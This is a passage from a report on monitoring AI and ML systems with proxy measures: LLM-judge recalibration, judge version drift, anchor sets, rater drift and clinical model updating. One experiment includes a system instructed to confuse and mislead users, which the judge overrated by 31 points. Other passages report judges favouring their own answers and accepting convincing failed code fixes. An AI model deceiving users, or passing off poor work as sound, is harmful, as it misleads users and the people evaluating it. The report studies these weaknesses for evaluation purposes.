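If a rule gave every claim the same estimate, the insurer's residual variance s² would be 0.09 at a 10% error rate. Detecting a bias of 2 points would then take about 1,760 labels, or nearly nine weeks at 200 audited claims a week. Detecting a bias of 5 points would take about 280 labels, or a week and a half.

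Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 labels per audit. With the same residual variance, an audit with 50 labels can reliably detect only biases of about 12 points or more, and one with 200 labels only biases of about 6 or more. The documentation for their *Causal Judge Evaluation* software includes a weekly audit of 48 labels with a status of "PASS". The audit's mean error is 0.7 points, but the range is −5 to +6 points, so an insurer with a tolerance of 2 points could not rely on that pass.

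A safer standard is to keep the rule only if the whole range for the average residual lies within the tolerance. For a tolerance of 2 points, this takes at least 860 labels, even if the measured bias is zero.

### Keep the rule, refit it or stop reporting levels

The operator can keep the rule if the audit rules out a harmful bias. If it finds one, the operator can refit the rule on current labels after checking for a broken data feed. A rule fitted to faulty records would be wrong again once engineers repaired the feed.

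If there are too few labels to refit, Landesberg and Narayan advise against using the proxy to report levels, such as "accuracy is 87%". The operator can still report results from the audit labels alone. Adding the average residual to the old estimates would correct the overall average, but they do not recommend it as the default because it does not fix errors in particular groups.

Refitting on the labels that triggered the alarm can introduce error into an unbiased rule. Such a rule fails a 5% test about one week in 20. With 200 labels, it fails only when the measured residual is at least 4.2 points, so refitting on those labels would add an error at least that large. A second random sample would usually reveal the false alarm.

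### Causal Judge Evaluation

Landesberg and Narayan tested this procedure on LLM judges. They use isotonic regression to convert a judge's score into an expected trusted label. Suppose equal numbers of outputs receive judge scores of 60, 70, 80 and 90, and their trusted labels average 0.50, 0.62, 0.58 and 0.80 respectively. The average label drops as the score rises from 70 to 80, which isotonic regression doesn't allow, so the method merges those two groups and gives both a value of 0.60. The fitted values have the same overall average as the labels.

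Scores outside the labelled range get the value at the nearest end of that range. The estimate could not drop below 0.50 even if the model became so bad that most scores fell below 60. Landesberg and Narayan therefore advise against reporting levels if more than 5% of new scores lie outside the range and the fitted curve is flat at its ends.

The main experiment used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots. Five systems answered every prompt:

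- Llama 3.3 70B, whose answers supplied the labels for fitting the rule
- the same model with a different random seed
- the larger Llama 3.1 405B
- the 70B model with altered instructions
- the 70B model with instructions to confuse and mislead the user

GPT-4.1 nano was the judge. GPT-5 supplied the trusted labels, at about 16 times the cost per answer.

For the four systems meant to be helpful, 95% intervals calculated from raw judge scores never contained the true average. The isotonic rule reduced the typical error from 8.3 points to 2.3 on a 100-point scale. Raw scores were much better for ranking systems than for estimating their averages, and put 91% of pairs in the right order. A rule that also used answer length raised this to 94%.

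The rule passed the transport test for the second seed, the larger model and the altered instructions, but it overestimated the misleading system's quality by 31 points (an average residual of −0.31). Landesberg and Narayan state that the ranking was still valid because this system's corrected score, about 0.48, was well below the others' scores of roughly 0.75. That holds only if 0.48 is the uncorrected score. If it is the score after subtracting 0.31, the uncorrected score would be about 0.79, and the misleading system would rank first.

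This experiment is limited evidence for monitoring. The trusted labels came from another language model with the same grading instructions, so the test could not detect mistakes that both models made. It also compared five systems on the same prompts rather than comparing periods. A bias of 31 points is far easier to detect than the biases that usually concern an operator. With a residual variance of 0.09, about ten labels would be enough to detect it.

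A smaller experiment on programming problems avoided the first limitation by taking its trusted labels from unit tests, which run the code to see whether it works. The rule passed for two versions of GPT-4o with different prompts but failed for GPT-4o mini, which had an average residual of −6.5 points. GPT-4o mini was also the judge, and Landesberg and Narayan suspect it favoured its own answers.

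### Opposite errors in different groups

An average residual of zero can hide large errors that cancel out. Suppose the insurer's rule assumes that the classifier is right on 92% of typed claims and 72% of handwritten ones, but the true figures are now 94% and 54%. With one claim in ten handwritten, both sets give 90% overall accuracy, so the rule passes. If the handwritten share then rises to 35%, the rule estimates 85% and the true accuracy is 80%.

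Landesberg and Narayan suggest testing the residuals separately for subgroups and for score ranges, which requires many more labels. An audit of 200 claims would include only about 20 handwritten ones, so it would miss even this 18-point error more often than not.

### The form of the rule assumes a kind of shift

Suppose an LLM judge passes 90% of good outputs (its sensitivity) and fails 80% of bad ones (its specificity). In the reference window, 80% of outputs were good, so the judge passed 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 76% of them. This week it passes 62%. The three rules in the table all give the correct 80% for the reference window.

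| What the rule assumes has not changed | Calculation for this week | Estimated share of good outputs |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's error rates on good and on bad outputs | (0.62 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) | 60% |
| The gap between the share of good outputs and the pass rate | 0.62 + (0.80 − 0.76) | 66% |
| How often a passed output and a failed output are good | 0.62 × 0.947 + 0.38 × 0.333 | 71% |

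The last calculation uses the shares of good outputs in the reference window, which were 94.7% among outputs the judge passed and 33.3% among those it failed. Quality has fallen by 20 points under one rule and 9 under another, and we cannot tell from the pass rate which is right.

The first rule suits label shift, which is why *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* recommends it. The last rule assumes that the shift doesn't change the probability of the true label given the verdict. Isotonic regression makes the same assumption about each score.

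Landesberg and Narayan compared the two approaches on human preferences between pairs of chatbot answers. They varied the share of positive labels in the fitting data and kept the share in the test data at about 51%. The correction by sensitivity and specificity had an average bias below 0.7 points at every share. The isotonic rule's estimate was 14 points too low when 30% of the fitting labels were positive and 14 points too high when 70% were. When the fitting and test shares matched, the isotonic rule was more accurate, with a typical error of 0.9 points compared with 3.2 for the correction.

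The correction by sensitivity and specificity is less precise because it divides by J = sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.7 in the example. The division also magnifies any mistake about the judge's error rates. Suppose the bad outputs become more convincing, and the judge passes 30% of them instead of 20%. If 40% of outputs are bad, the pass rate rises by 4 points and the corrected estimate by 4/0.7, or about 6 points. With a J of 0.3, the estimate would rise by 13 points.

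Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a case where this reversed a comparison. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, with Mistral Large as the judge. J was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers but 0.38 for Qwen's. Using one set of error rates for both models identified the wrong model as more accurate, with high confidence. An insurer that replaced its model but kept the old correction would risk the same error.

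Fiedler therefore recommends estimating J for each model and checking whether the difference could be zero. Passing this check is necessary but does not prove that the error rates are the same. In the example, an audit of 200 outputs would include about 80 bad ones, so the insurer could estimate specificity only to within about 9 percentage points.

The correction saves few labels if the operator has to re-estimate the error rates each time. With 100 labelled good outputs and 100 labelled bad ones, the estimate of 60% would have a margin of error of about 7 points. Labelling 200 random current outputs without using the judge would give nearly the same margin. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, and none gave a more precise estimate than using the same number of human labels directly. The correction is therefore most useful when the operator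 can reuse old labels, which is only safe if the error rates have not changed.

When trusted labels exist only for an earlier period or another site, *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (Shi, Liu and Zhou, 2026) applies importance weighting to them. This weighting is valid only under covariate shift.

### How much of the rule to refit

Medical researchers face the same choice with clinical prediction models, which use a patient's measurements to estimate the probability of an outcome such as death. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* uses the term calibration drift for a growing gap between predicted and observed rates. For example, the EuroSCORE model of the risk of dying after heart surgery soon became outdated because patients' outcomes improved quickly.

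A common way to recalibrate such a model is to adjust its log-odds, where the odds are p/(1 − p):

log-odds(new) = a + b · log-odds(old)

Fitting only the intercept a, with b fixed at 1, shifts every prediction up or down so that the average matches the observed rate. Fitting the slope b as well changes how far apart the predictions are. According to *Perioperative risk scores*, a calibration slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme.

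The next table shows both adjustments applied to the insurer's confidence scores, which are expressed as the chance that an answer is wrong. The adjustments use all the labels from the week after the policy terms changed.

| Claims | Old rule | Actually wrong | Intercept refitted | Intercept and slope refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2% | 8% | 3.4% | 7.4% |
| 3,000 | 10% | 15% | 16.0% | 17.2% |
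| 2,000 | 30% | 32.5% | 42.4% | 30.7% |
| Average | 10% | 15% | 15% | 15% |

Both refitted rules get the average right. Refitting only the intercept works poorly here because most of the new mistakes are among high-confidence claims. The fitted slope of 0.56 narrows the spread of the predictions and brings them closer to the true rates. Isotonic regression on these three groups would reproduce the true rates exactly with 10,000 labels, but with 200 it would also reproduce much of the chance variation.

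The choice of method depends on how the rule has failed and how many labels are available. The review *Learning from drops* recommends adjusting the intercept, or the intercept and slope, when a model still ranks patients well. It recommends re-estimating the effects of individual predictors only when their relation to the outcome has changed substantially.

Studies of clinical models mostly favour small updates. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that every updating strategy performed better overall than leaving the model alone. Simple recalibration did best when updates were frequent and used the most recent data. Refitting the whole model never did better than recalibration, and often needed much more data to match it.

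*Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* (Ma, Jia and Zhang) similarly found that the score continued to rank adolescents about equally well across survey waves, but its absolute risk estimates became inaccurate. When the error was mainly in the overall level, adjusting the intercept was more reliable than refitting the whole score on a small number of current outcomes.

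### Schedules, triggers and rolling windows

An operator can refit on a fixed schedule, as the developers of QRISK, a clinical risk model, now do every year. A schedule is simple and does not depend on a test that might miss the problem, but it can replace a good rule with a worse one. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* found that, in simulations with a constant event rate, the calibration intercept and slope were further from ideal in updated models than in a model left alone. When the event rate changed over time, the intercept of the model left alone steadily worsened. Ma and colleagues also warn that routine updating can add variability.

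A rolling window refits the rule on only the most recent labels. A longer window reduces chance error but responds more slowly to change. Suppose the insurer corrects its rule each week by the average residual over the window, with 200 audit labels a week and a residual variance of 0.09. The table gives the typical error of the corrected estimate in two situations.

| Window | No change in the rule's bias | Bias grows by 0.5 points a week |
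|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 2.1 points | 2.1 points |
| 4 weeks | 1.1 points | 1.3 points |
| 12 weeks | 0.6 points | 2.8 points |

More data always help if the bias is constant, but if the bias is growing, the 12-week average lags it by 2.75 points. After an abrupt change, the insurer should discard the older labels because they reflect a relationship that no longer exists.

Even a very large recent sample can mislead if it covers too short a time. In *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?*, Liu (2026) used data on 40.4 million adverts shown over ten days to study three models that predict whether people will click on an advert. Liu trained the models on five days of data and tested them on the next four, then repeated this with both periods moved one day later. Before each test day, Liu recalibrated the models on data from the preceding hours, with isotonic regression and with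 Platt scaling, which fits an intercept and slope.

With a six-hour window, recalibration increased the expected calibration error (ECE) in 14 to 17 of 48 cases, depending on the random seed. These windows held at least 620,000 adverts, so small samples were not the main cause. One model's predictions for 29 October were only 0.07 percentage points too high on average. In the last six hours of the previous day, its predictions had been 1 percentage point too low, so a correction fitted on those hours would have raised predictions that needed no change.

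In a comparison on the same test data, a 12-hour window reduced the number of harmful cases from 13–17 to 3–5, out of 36. A 24-hour window raised the number again. A random 5% of the 12-hour window, about as many adverts as in one hour, retained 88% of the improvement. For the insurer, this suggests spreading audit labels over the whole week instead of checking 200 claims from Monday morning. The best window length will differ because insurance claims do not follow the same daily pattern as clicks.

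A trigger limits refitting to periods when a test finds a problem. Liu tried recalibrating only when the calibration error was large enough in the recent window, but this did not help when applied to the other training period. The calibration error also did not grow steadily with time since training, so a rule's age was a poor guide to when it needed refitting.

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a recalibration trigger in regular use. Each week, human raters label about 300 explanations of why a service recommended a title. The team adjusts the LLM judge only if its agreement with the raters falls outside a band based on how much the raters agree among themselves. Agreement stayed within the band throughout a large online A/B test. The band widens when the raters disagree more, so hard cases alone are less likely to trigger an adjustment,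 but a real decline in the judge could go unnoticed in those weeks. Human review repeatedly found kinds of failure that the agreement scores did not show.

A trigger can also fire too late. Correcting the insurer's rule with 200 labels has a typical error of 2.1 points, so it improves the estimate whenever the old bias is larger than that. But the transport test reliably detects only biases of about 6 points or more. If the bias is between 2.1 and 6 points, refitting would improve the estimate, but the test would often pass. Refitting on a fixed schedule with a long window, and again after a confirmed alarm, would handle both slow and sudden changes. If an LLM judge supplies the proxy, the insurer should also rescore an anchor set, the fixed human-labelled items that *Who Drifted* proposes, before refitting.

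### Keeping the original baseline

Refitting the rule should make a decline easier to measure, but it can hide the decline if the operator also changes the baseline. After the policy terms change, the refitted rule correctly estimates an error rate of 15%. The insurer should compare this with the original 10%. If it instead adopts the latest quarter as the reference window, the baseline becomes 15% and the alarm stops.

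Resetting the baseline regularly can hide a slow decline for years. Suppose a model's error rate starts at 10% and rises by 0.5 points a month, and the insurer using it resets the baseline every quarter. Each quarter's rise is only 1.5 points, within a tolerance of 2 points. After two years, the error rate has reached 22% without triggering an alarm.

The insurer can avoid this by keeping the acceptable error rate fixed unless it makes a separate decision to change it. It should also record the average residual before each refit, because a series of corrections in the same direction is evidence of a trend that the refitted rule no longer shows.

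A new intercept corrects a proxy's average but cannot restore its ability to rank cases. Ma and colleagues recommend monitoring calibration and ranking separately, on current cases set aside for monitoring.

### Including the rule's own error in the interval

An interval for the estimated error rate has to allow for two sources of chance error:

total variance = variance from the cases scored + variance from fitting the rule

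Operators often treat the fitted rule as exact, which leaves out the second part of the uncertainty. For the insurer's 10,000 claims, the 95% range from the confidence scores alone is about 0.6 points either side. If the insurer has corrected the rule with 200 audit labels, the full range is about 4.2 points either side, and scoring ten times as many claims would hardly narrow it.

Landesberg and Narayan tested three ways of calculating 95% intervals by measuring how often the intervals contained the true average. The jackknife refits the rule several times, each time leaving out some of the labels, to see how much the estimate varies. The bootstrap refits it on many random resamples of the data. They combined the bootstrap with a correction based on the average residual, much like prediction-powered inference.

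| Share of outputs with trusted labels | Rule treated as exact | Jackknife | Bootstrap with residual correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22% | 80% | 95% |
| 10% | 30% | 80% | 96% |
| 25% | 42% | 84% | 97% |
| 50% | 56% | 87% | 97% |

With 1,000 outputs and 50 labels, about 90% of the total variance came from fitting the rule. These results exclude the misleading system, because the rule did not carry over to it. The bootstrap can measure the uncertainty from having few labels, but not the bias from having only old labels.

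The same split of the variance shows how to divide a budget between labels and scores. If n is the number of scored outputs and m the number with labels, Landesberg and Narayan derive the best ratio as

m / n = √(cost of a score / cost of a label) · √(σ²_fit / σ²_score)

where σ²_fit/m is the variance from fitting the rule and σ²_score/n is the variance from the outputs scored. In their experiment, a score cost 6.4% as much as a label and the variance ratio was 0.45, so the best share to label was about 17%. If a human label cost 1,000 times as much as a score, with the same variance ratio, it would be about 2%.

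## What if the judge or the reference itself changes?

A product's score can change even when the product has stayed the same, because an LLM judge's provider or operator can update the judge. *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem* reports an extreme example in which three successive versions of a judge's prompt, applied to the same eight saved outputs, produced average scores of 0, 8 and 10 out of 10.

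If the judge's bias is its average score minus the true average quality, then

change in score = change in quality + change in the judge's bias

A 5-point fall in the judge's score could mean that quality fell by 5 points, that the judge became 5 points stricter, or that quality rose by 3 points while the judge became 8 points stricter. The operator needs another measurement to tell which happened.

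### Testing the judge on fixed anchors

*Who Drifted* takes this measurement from its anchor set. Because the outputs in the set are fixed, a change in the product cannot affect how the judge scores them. The method has four steps:

1. Before monitoring starts, the operator records the average gap between the judge's scores and the human labels on the anchors.
2. After every few live cases, the current judge rescores one randomly chosen anchor.
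3. One sequential test looks for a fall in the live scores, and another looks for a change in the anchor gap in either direction. Both hold at all times, so the operator can check them after every case.
4. A rule combines the two tests and names the cause.

| Live test | Anchor test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | No alarm | No change |
| Alarm | No alarm up to W cases later | Product |
| No alarm | Alarm | Judge |
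| Alarm | Alarm earlier, or up to W cases later | Judge |

The waiting period W is necessary because a stricter judge also lowers the live scores, and the live test may detect the change before the anchor test does. If only the product has changed, the probability of wrongly attributing the change to the judge stays below a preset limit (10% in the experiments), however long W is.

They used two datasets with human ratings, one of chatbot answers and one of summaries. For each condition, they simulated 60 streams of 1,200 cases, with any change occurring after case 300. In the main set-up, the judge rescored one of 200 anchors after every five live cases.

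In one test, Gemini 3.5 Flash silently replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, which raised most scores by 2 to 7 points on a 100-point scale. The anchor test detected this in 60 of 60 streams of chatbot answers, with a median delay of about 500 cases, and in 50 of 60 streams of summaries. With only 50 anchors and one rescoring every 20 cases, it detected the change in 4 of 60 streams on each dataset. The rule never attributed the change to the product, but the live test detects only falls in quality, so a more lenient judge was very unlikely to trigger it.

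A stricter scoring prompt was a harder test because it lowered most scores, by up to 15 points on the chatbot answers. The rule correctly attributed 110 of 120 runs with a W of 300 cases, and 91 with a W of 50. On the summaries, where the prompt lowered scores further, the rule correctly attributed all 120 runs with a W of 300.

In half of these runs the product had also become worse, and the rule counts "judge" as the correct verdict for them too. A verdict of "judge" therefore doesn't mean the product is fine. The operator still has to check the product after understanding the judge's new scores.

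Having too few anchors can lead the rule to attribute a change in the judge to the product, which is worse than missing the change. In another test, the judge's scores fell by 25 points while the product stayed the same. With 50 anchors and one rescoring every 20 cases, the rule made this error in 48 of 60 runs on chatbot answers.

*Who Drifted* also tested what it describes as the usual industry practice, a z-test that compares a rolling window of recent anchor gaps with the baseline after every new observation. At a 5% significance level, the z-test raised a false alarm in 75% of stable streams of chatbot answers, compared with 3% for the sequential test.

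### Live scores fall by 5 points and anchor scores by 4

Suppose the insurer uses a language model to write letters explaining its decisions, and an LLM judge scores 1,000 letters a week on a scale of 0 to 100. The insurer also has 200 anchor letters with human scores.

| Average score | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live letters, by the judge | 80 | 75 | −5 |
| Anchor letters, by the judge | 78 | 74 | −4 |
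| Anchor letters, by humans | 76 | 76 | 0 |

The judge has become 4 points stricter on the anchors. Subtracting this from the live change suggests that the letters became 1 point worse.

The estimate is imprecise. If the standard deviation is 20 points for live scores and 12 points for the changes on individual anchors, the 95% range extends about 2.4 points either side of the estimate. The letters could have become anywhere from 3.4 points worse to 1.4 points better.

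The subtraction also assumes that the judge's bias changed by the same amount on the live letters as on the anchors. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) lists several reasons why bias can depend on the output, including that judges may give higher scores to longer answers or to answers from their own model family. If the live letters are longer than the anchors and the new judge rewards length more than the old one did, the switch may have raised scores more on the live letters than on the anchors.

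| Change in the judge's bias on live letters | True change in quality |
|---|---|
| −1 | −4 |
| −4 | −1 |
| −7 | +2 |

All three rows fit the same live and anchor scores. If the old judge is still available, the insurer can narrow them down by having both versions score this week's letters. If the old version's average is 76, the new version is only 1 point stricter on current letters, and the other 4 points of the fall would have appeared without the update.

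### How judge updates differ between anchors and other outputs

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) measured this problem by having old and new versions of three open-weight judges score the same machine-learning research proposals. The proposals included 48 anchors, half of them chosen as clearly sound or clearly flawed, and a larger pool selected without regard to flaws. They expressed each score change in standard deviations of the scores in its set.

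Qwen 3.6 was about 0.3 standard deviations more lenient than Qwen 3.5 on both the anchors and the pool, so the anchors gave a good estimate of the average change. Gemma 4 was 0.30 stricter than Gemma 3 on the anchors but only 0.11 stricter on the pool. The pool average combined opposite changes: Gemma 4 was 0.80 stricter on the weakest third of proposals and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third. If a product improved, its outputs would move towards the range where Gemma 4 was more lenient, so a correction based on weak anchors would have the wrong sign.

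Anchors can also understate a change. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on the anchors, but 0.73 stricter on the pool.

The third open-weight judge, Mistral Small 3.2, gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote a specific explanation for each one. No correction could repair this failure. A monitor that tracked only the average would have recorded it as a moderate shift towards leniency.

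Zhang and Yang therefore propose checking a new judge for three kinds of change before using it:

| Kind of change | Evidence on the anchors | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | Most outputs get the same score, or good and bad outputs get similar scores | Do not use the new judge |
| Order | Outputs change rank more than when one version scores them twice | Rescore the old outputs or keep the old judge |
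| Level | Scores shift but the order holds | Recalibrate on the anchors |

The check takes about 200 judge calls. Zhang and Yang formalised its thresholds after seeing most of their data, so the results are weak evidence that the same thresholds suit other tasks. When they later applied the check to the two GPT versions, it recommended recalibration. Recalibration reduced pass/fail disagreement between the two versions from 33% to 19% of proposals in the pool.

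### A fixed judge can still misjudge a new product

Rescoring anchors shows whether the judge has changed, but not whether it judges new outputs correctly. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) studied this with 35 AI coding agents that each tried to fix the same 250 software problems. Automated tests showed which fixes worked, and three LLM judges decided whether each fix was correct without seeing the test results.

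The judges were more likely to accept failed fixes from stronger agents. An agent's success rate had an average rank correlation of 0.82 with the judges' tendency to accept its failures, relative to other agents' failures on the same problems. Suppose an agent's fixes fail half the time both before and after an update, but the new failures are more convincing and the judge accepts 56% of them instead of 40%. The judged success rate then rises by 8 percentage points although the agent has not improved.

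Li found a similar case when comparing a coding agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its successor, which had a new set-up and a higher effort setting. The measured success rate changed by −0.4 points, with a 95% range from −5.2 to +4.4. GPT-5 mini put the change at +8.0 points and GPT-6 Sol put it at +9.6. Neither judge had changed, so anchors would not have revealed the problem.

Across 20 pairs of versions and three judges, the judges' estimates of the difference between versions were off by 3.8 points on average. Correcting these estimates with the judges' error rates on the old version increased the error to 19.5 points. Li therefore recommends labelling current outputs from both versions. With 80 labelled problems, adding the judge's verdicts to such an audit narrowed the interval for the difference by only 5%.

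### Do better judges or more votes help?

An operator might upgrade the judge to try to avoid these problems. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compares four Qwen3 models of increasing size and four successive releases of MiniMax M2 as judges on four datasets with human judgments.

They tested 18 judge upgrades on the three datasets where judges compare pairs of answers. Only two upgrades produced a statistically reliable gain in accuracy, both from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size up. On LLMBar, a dataset designed to mislead judges, that upgrade raised accuracy from 46.3% to 61.7%. None of the MiniMax upgrades produced a reliable gain, and no judge was the most accurate on every dataset.

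Stronger judges were less biased but still showed some bias. When Yang and colleagues swapped the order of two answers, the smallest Qwen3 model changed 32% of its verdicts and the MiniMax models changed 12% to 15%. Adding harmless filler text to an answer affected the smallest Qwen3 model about four times as often as the MiniMax models. Upgrading the judge can therefore shift a product's score by changing these biases, even if the judge's accuracy hardly changes.

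Asking the same judge repeatedly and taking a majority vote improved accuracy only slightly, because the judge tended to repeat its mistakes. On LLMBar, the correlation between errors in repeated verdicts was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax. With five votes instead of one, the smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy rose only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Juries of different models also did worse than independent voters would have. For monitoring, more votes can reduce random variation in the score but cannot remove a bias the votes share.

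### Raters and guidelines change

Human labels are the reference for both the judge and the product, but the standard people use to label can change. The old anchor labels are then out of date, and a judge updated to follow the new standard would trigger the anchor test even though it had become more useful. *Who Drifted* therefore recommends relabelling the anchors periodically.

Sometimes the written rules for labelling change. *PrionNER* (2026), a dataset of labelled terms from research on prion diseases, documents several cases. Annotators did not label "brain" as an anatomical location under the first guidelines, but they did under the final ones. They also labelled "died" and "death" as complications only under the final guidelines. A model that followed the final guidelines would seem to make mistakes if an operator tested it against the early labels.

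Raters can also start labelling differently while the rules stay the same. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), annotators marked sentences in research papers that they found annoying. For papers from 2026, one annotator's marking rate rose from 5.6% in one batch to 10.0% in another, labelled on a different day. The study included 80 repeated items, hidden among the rest, to check for such changes, and this annotator gave 67 of them the same label both times.

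A rater's accuracy can fall within a single session. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) describes a crowd worker who labelled almost all of the first 120 images correctly but was much less accurate on the remaining 80. The researchers picked this worker as an example of abrupt change, so the case doesn't show how common the problem is.

The insurer could mix 20 closed files into each weekly audit as hidden repeats, without telling the investigators. It should also assign old and new claims to investigators at random. If one investigator labelled the reference window and another labels current claims, a difference in their standards would look like a change in the classifier.

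### When the recorded outcome is a stand-in

Even an outcome recorded by a computer may differ from what the operator wants to know. In *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026) trained models on loans issued in 2013 and tested them on loans issued in 2016. They labeled each loan by whether the lender's data recorded a default, which is a proxy for the borrower's credit risk.

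The models ranked the newer loans about as well as the older ones, with AUROCs between 0.61 and 0.66 in both years. But the recorded default rate rose from 15.6% to 23.3%, and the models' probabilities became too low. Refitting only the intercept reduced the expected calibration error from 0.071–0.081 to 0.005–0.029.

This could mean that borrowers had become riskier, but the dataset's creators had also removed every loan that was still being repaid, which can inflate the default rate. Suppose 16 of 100 loans will eventually default. If 12 have defaulted and 40 have been fully repaid when the data are collected, leaving out the other 48 gives a default rate of 12/52, or 23%, rather than 16%. Shoeibi and colleagues could not check whether this had happened, because the dataset does not include the loans' terms or the date of collection.

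Recalibrating the model to predict higher probabilities is correct if borrowers are riskier, but would make it overstate risk if the rise comes from unfinished loans. A lender with complete records could avoid the ambiguity by comparing defaults within the same period after each loan began, such as the first 12 months.

The study's other tests found no strong evidence that the relation between borrowers' features and default had changed, but they could have missed a modest change. When Shoeibi and colleagues deliberately altered some of the labels, the tests responded clearly only to the largest alteration, 9.2% of labels, and only for one of the three types of model.

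### When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

If doctors prevent the deterioration that a hospital's model predicts, a correct alert looks like a false alarm. A model can therefore appear less accurate the more it helps patients, as Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) point out in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*.

Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients, and 60 of the flagged patients would deteriorate without the alert. Treatment prompted by the alerts prevents 24 of those 60 cases.

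| | Without the alerts | With the alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 60 of 100 | 36 of 100 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 40 of 900 | 40 of 900 |
| Precision | 60% | 36% |
| Recall | 60% | 47% |

Ansari and colleagues correct for this by estimating how much the model changes the overall rate of deterioration:

true precision = observed precision − (change in overall rate) / (share of patients flagged)

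Here the overall rate falls by 2.4 percentage points and the model flags 10% of patients, so the true precision is 36% + 24% = 60%. The hospital cannot observe the 2.4-point fall directly. It has to estimate the treatment's effect, which requires data on everything that influences both who is treated and who deteriorates. The formula also assumes that the model affects care only through its alerts.

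A hospital could instead withhold the alerts from a random group of patients and measure the model's accuracy on them. Ansari and colleagues object that this may put patients at risk once doctors rely on the model. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) suggests a limited version, in which an operator periodically runs a randomised test on some cases to see whether predictions are changing outcomes.

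Monitoring only untreated patients avoids withholding alerts, but doctors tend to treat those with the highest predicted risk. The untreated group's overall error rate would therefore change whenever doctors began to trust the model more. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* recommends comparing untreated patients who have the same predicted risk. This works if, among all patients with the same predicted risk, the decision to treat is unrelated to what would happen without treatment.

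Monitoring untreated patients can also work when doctors use information that the model lacks, as long as the resulting bias stays constant. Suppose that among patients with a predicted risk of 20%, doctors recognise and treat the sickest, so only 15% of the untreated ones deteriorate. If that rate later rises to 22% and the doctors' selection has not changed, the risk for the whole group has also risen by 7 points. If doctors trusted the model enough to treat almost everyone it flagged, too few untreated patients would remain to detect a change quickly.

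High accuracy can also be a sign of harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy only to cancer patients who a model predicts will live longer. The model predicts short survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but those tumours respond best to radiotherapy. Without treatment these patients die sooner, so the model's predictions separate them from the other patients even better than before. The hospital would need to monitor survival as well as accuracy, although survival can also change for reasons unrelated to the model.

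### Linking an old standard to a new one

Health statisticians have long had to compare figures recorded under different standards. When the United States adopted the ninth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) in 1979, the recorded death rate from a group of kidney diseases rose by more than 70% in a year because of the new rules. Statisticians measure such breaks by classifying the same deaths under both revisions, a method called bridge coding. The US public health agency CDC (2001) defines the comparability ratio as the number of deaths assigned to a cause under the new revision divided by the number under the old one.

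Suppose the insurer gives its investigators stricter guidance on what counts as proof of damage, while the policy terms stay the same. Investigators label 400 recent claims under both the old and the new guidance, without seeing the earlier labels.

| Classifier's answers | Right under new guidance | Wrong under new guidance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right under old guidance | 340 | 20 | 360 |
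| Wrong under old guidance | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Total | 348 | 52 | 400 |

The same classifier on the same claims has an error rate of 10% under the old guidance and 13% under the new. If the insurer later measures 14% under the new guidance, that corresponds to about 11% under the old, which is within its tolerance of 2 points.

With 400 claims, the 3-point difference has a margin of error of 2.6 points, and reducing this to 1 point would take about 2,650 claims. The difference may vary by claim type. If the guidance mainly affects storm damage, the insurer should estimate the link separately for storm claims, because their share changes with the season.

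Statistics Canada's *Comparability of ICD-10 and ICD-9 for Mortality Statistics in Canada* explains that a comparability ratio measures only the net effect of a change. If 40 answers were marked wrong under each version of the guidance, the ratio would be 1 even if only ten answers were marked wrong under both. The insurer could still compare the totals for that month, but the totals could diverge as soon as the mix of claims changed. The insurer should not combine the two sets of labels to train an error predictor.

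The new policy terms for flooded cellars are a different case, because they change which claims the insurer has to pay, so the correct label for the same claim can differ between the old and new terms. Relabelling old cellar claims would show how the classifier would have performed under the new terms, but subtracting the difference from current error rates would hide real mistakes. The insurer should measure current claims against the new terms and keep the old results as a separate series.

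## How have proxies performed in deployed systems?

Most of the evidence on proxies comes from simulations and replays of old data. Naveed and colleagues searched specifically for work on monitoring in production and included only methods that practitioners had developed or used. Even so, live evaluations were rare among the 78 sources that presented an approach or tool.

| Type of evaluation | Sources |
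|---|---|
| None, only claims about use in production | 45 |
| Public dataset | 11 |
| Proprietary dataset | 11 |
| User study | 2 |
| Live production | 9 |

Of the 45 sources without an evaluation, 42 are tool websites or other sources outside academic publishing. Some vendors instead report how many teams use their product (4,000 in one case) or how many predictions it monitors (10 billion in another), but these figures don't measure whether the tool detects when a model gets worse. The evidence is thinnest for generative AI, where 33 of 50 sources are tool websites. Almost no field evidence exists on concept shift, and hardly any of the sources describe monitoring for it.

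### Why public incidents do not give a failure rate

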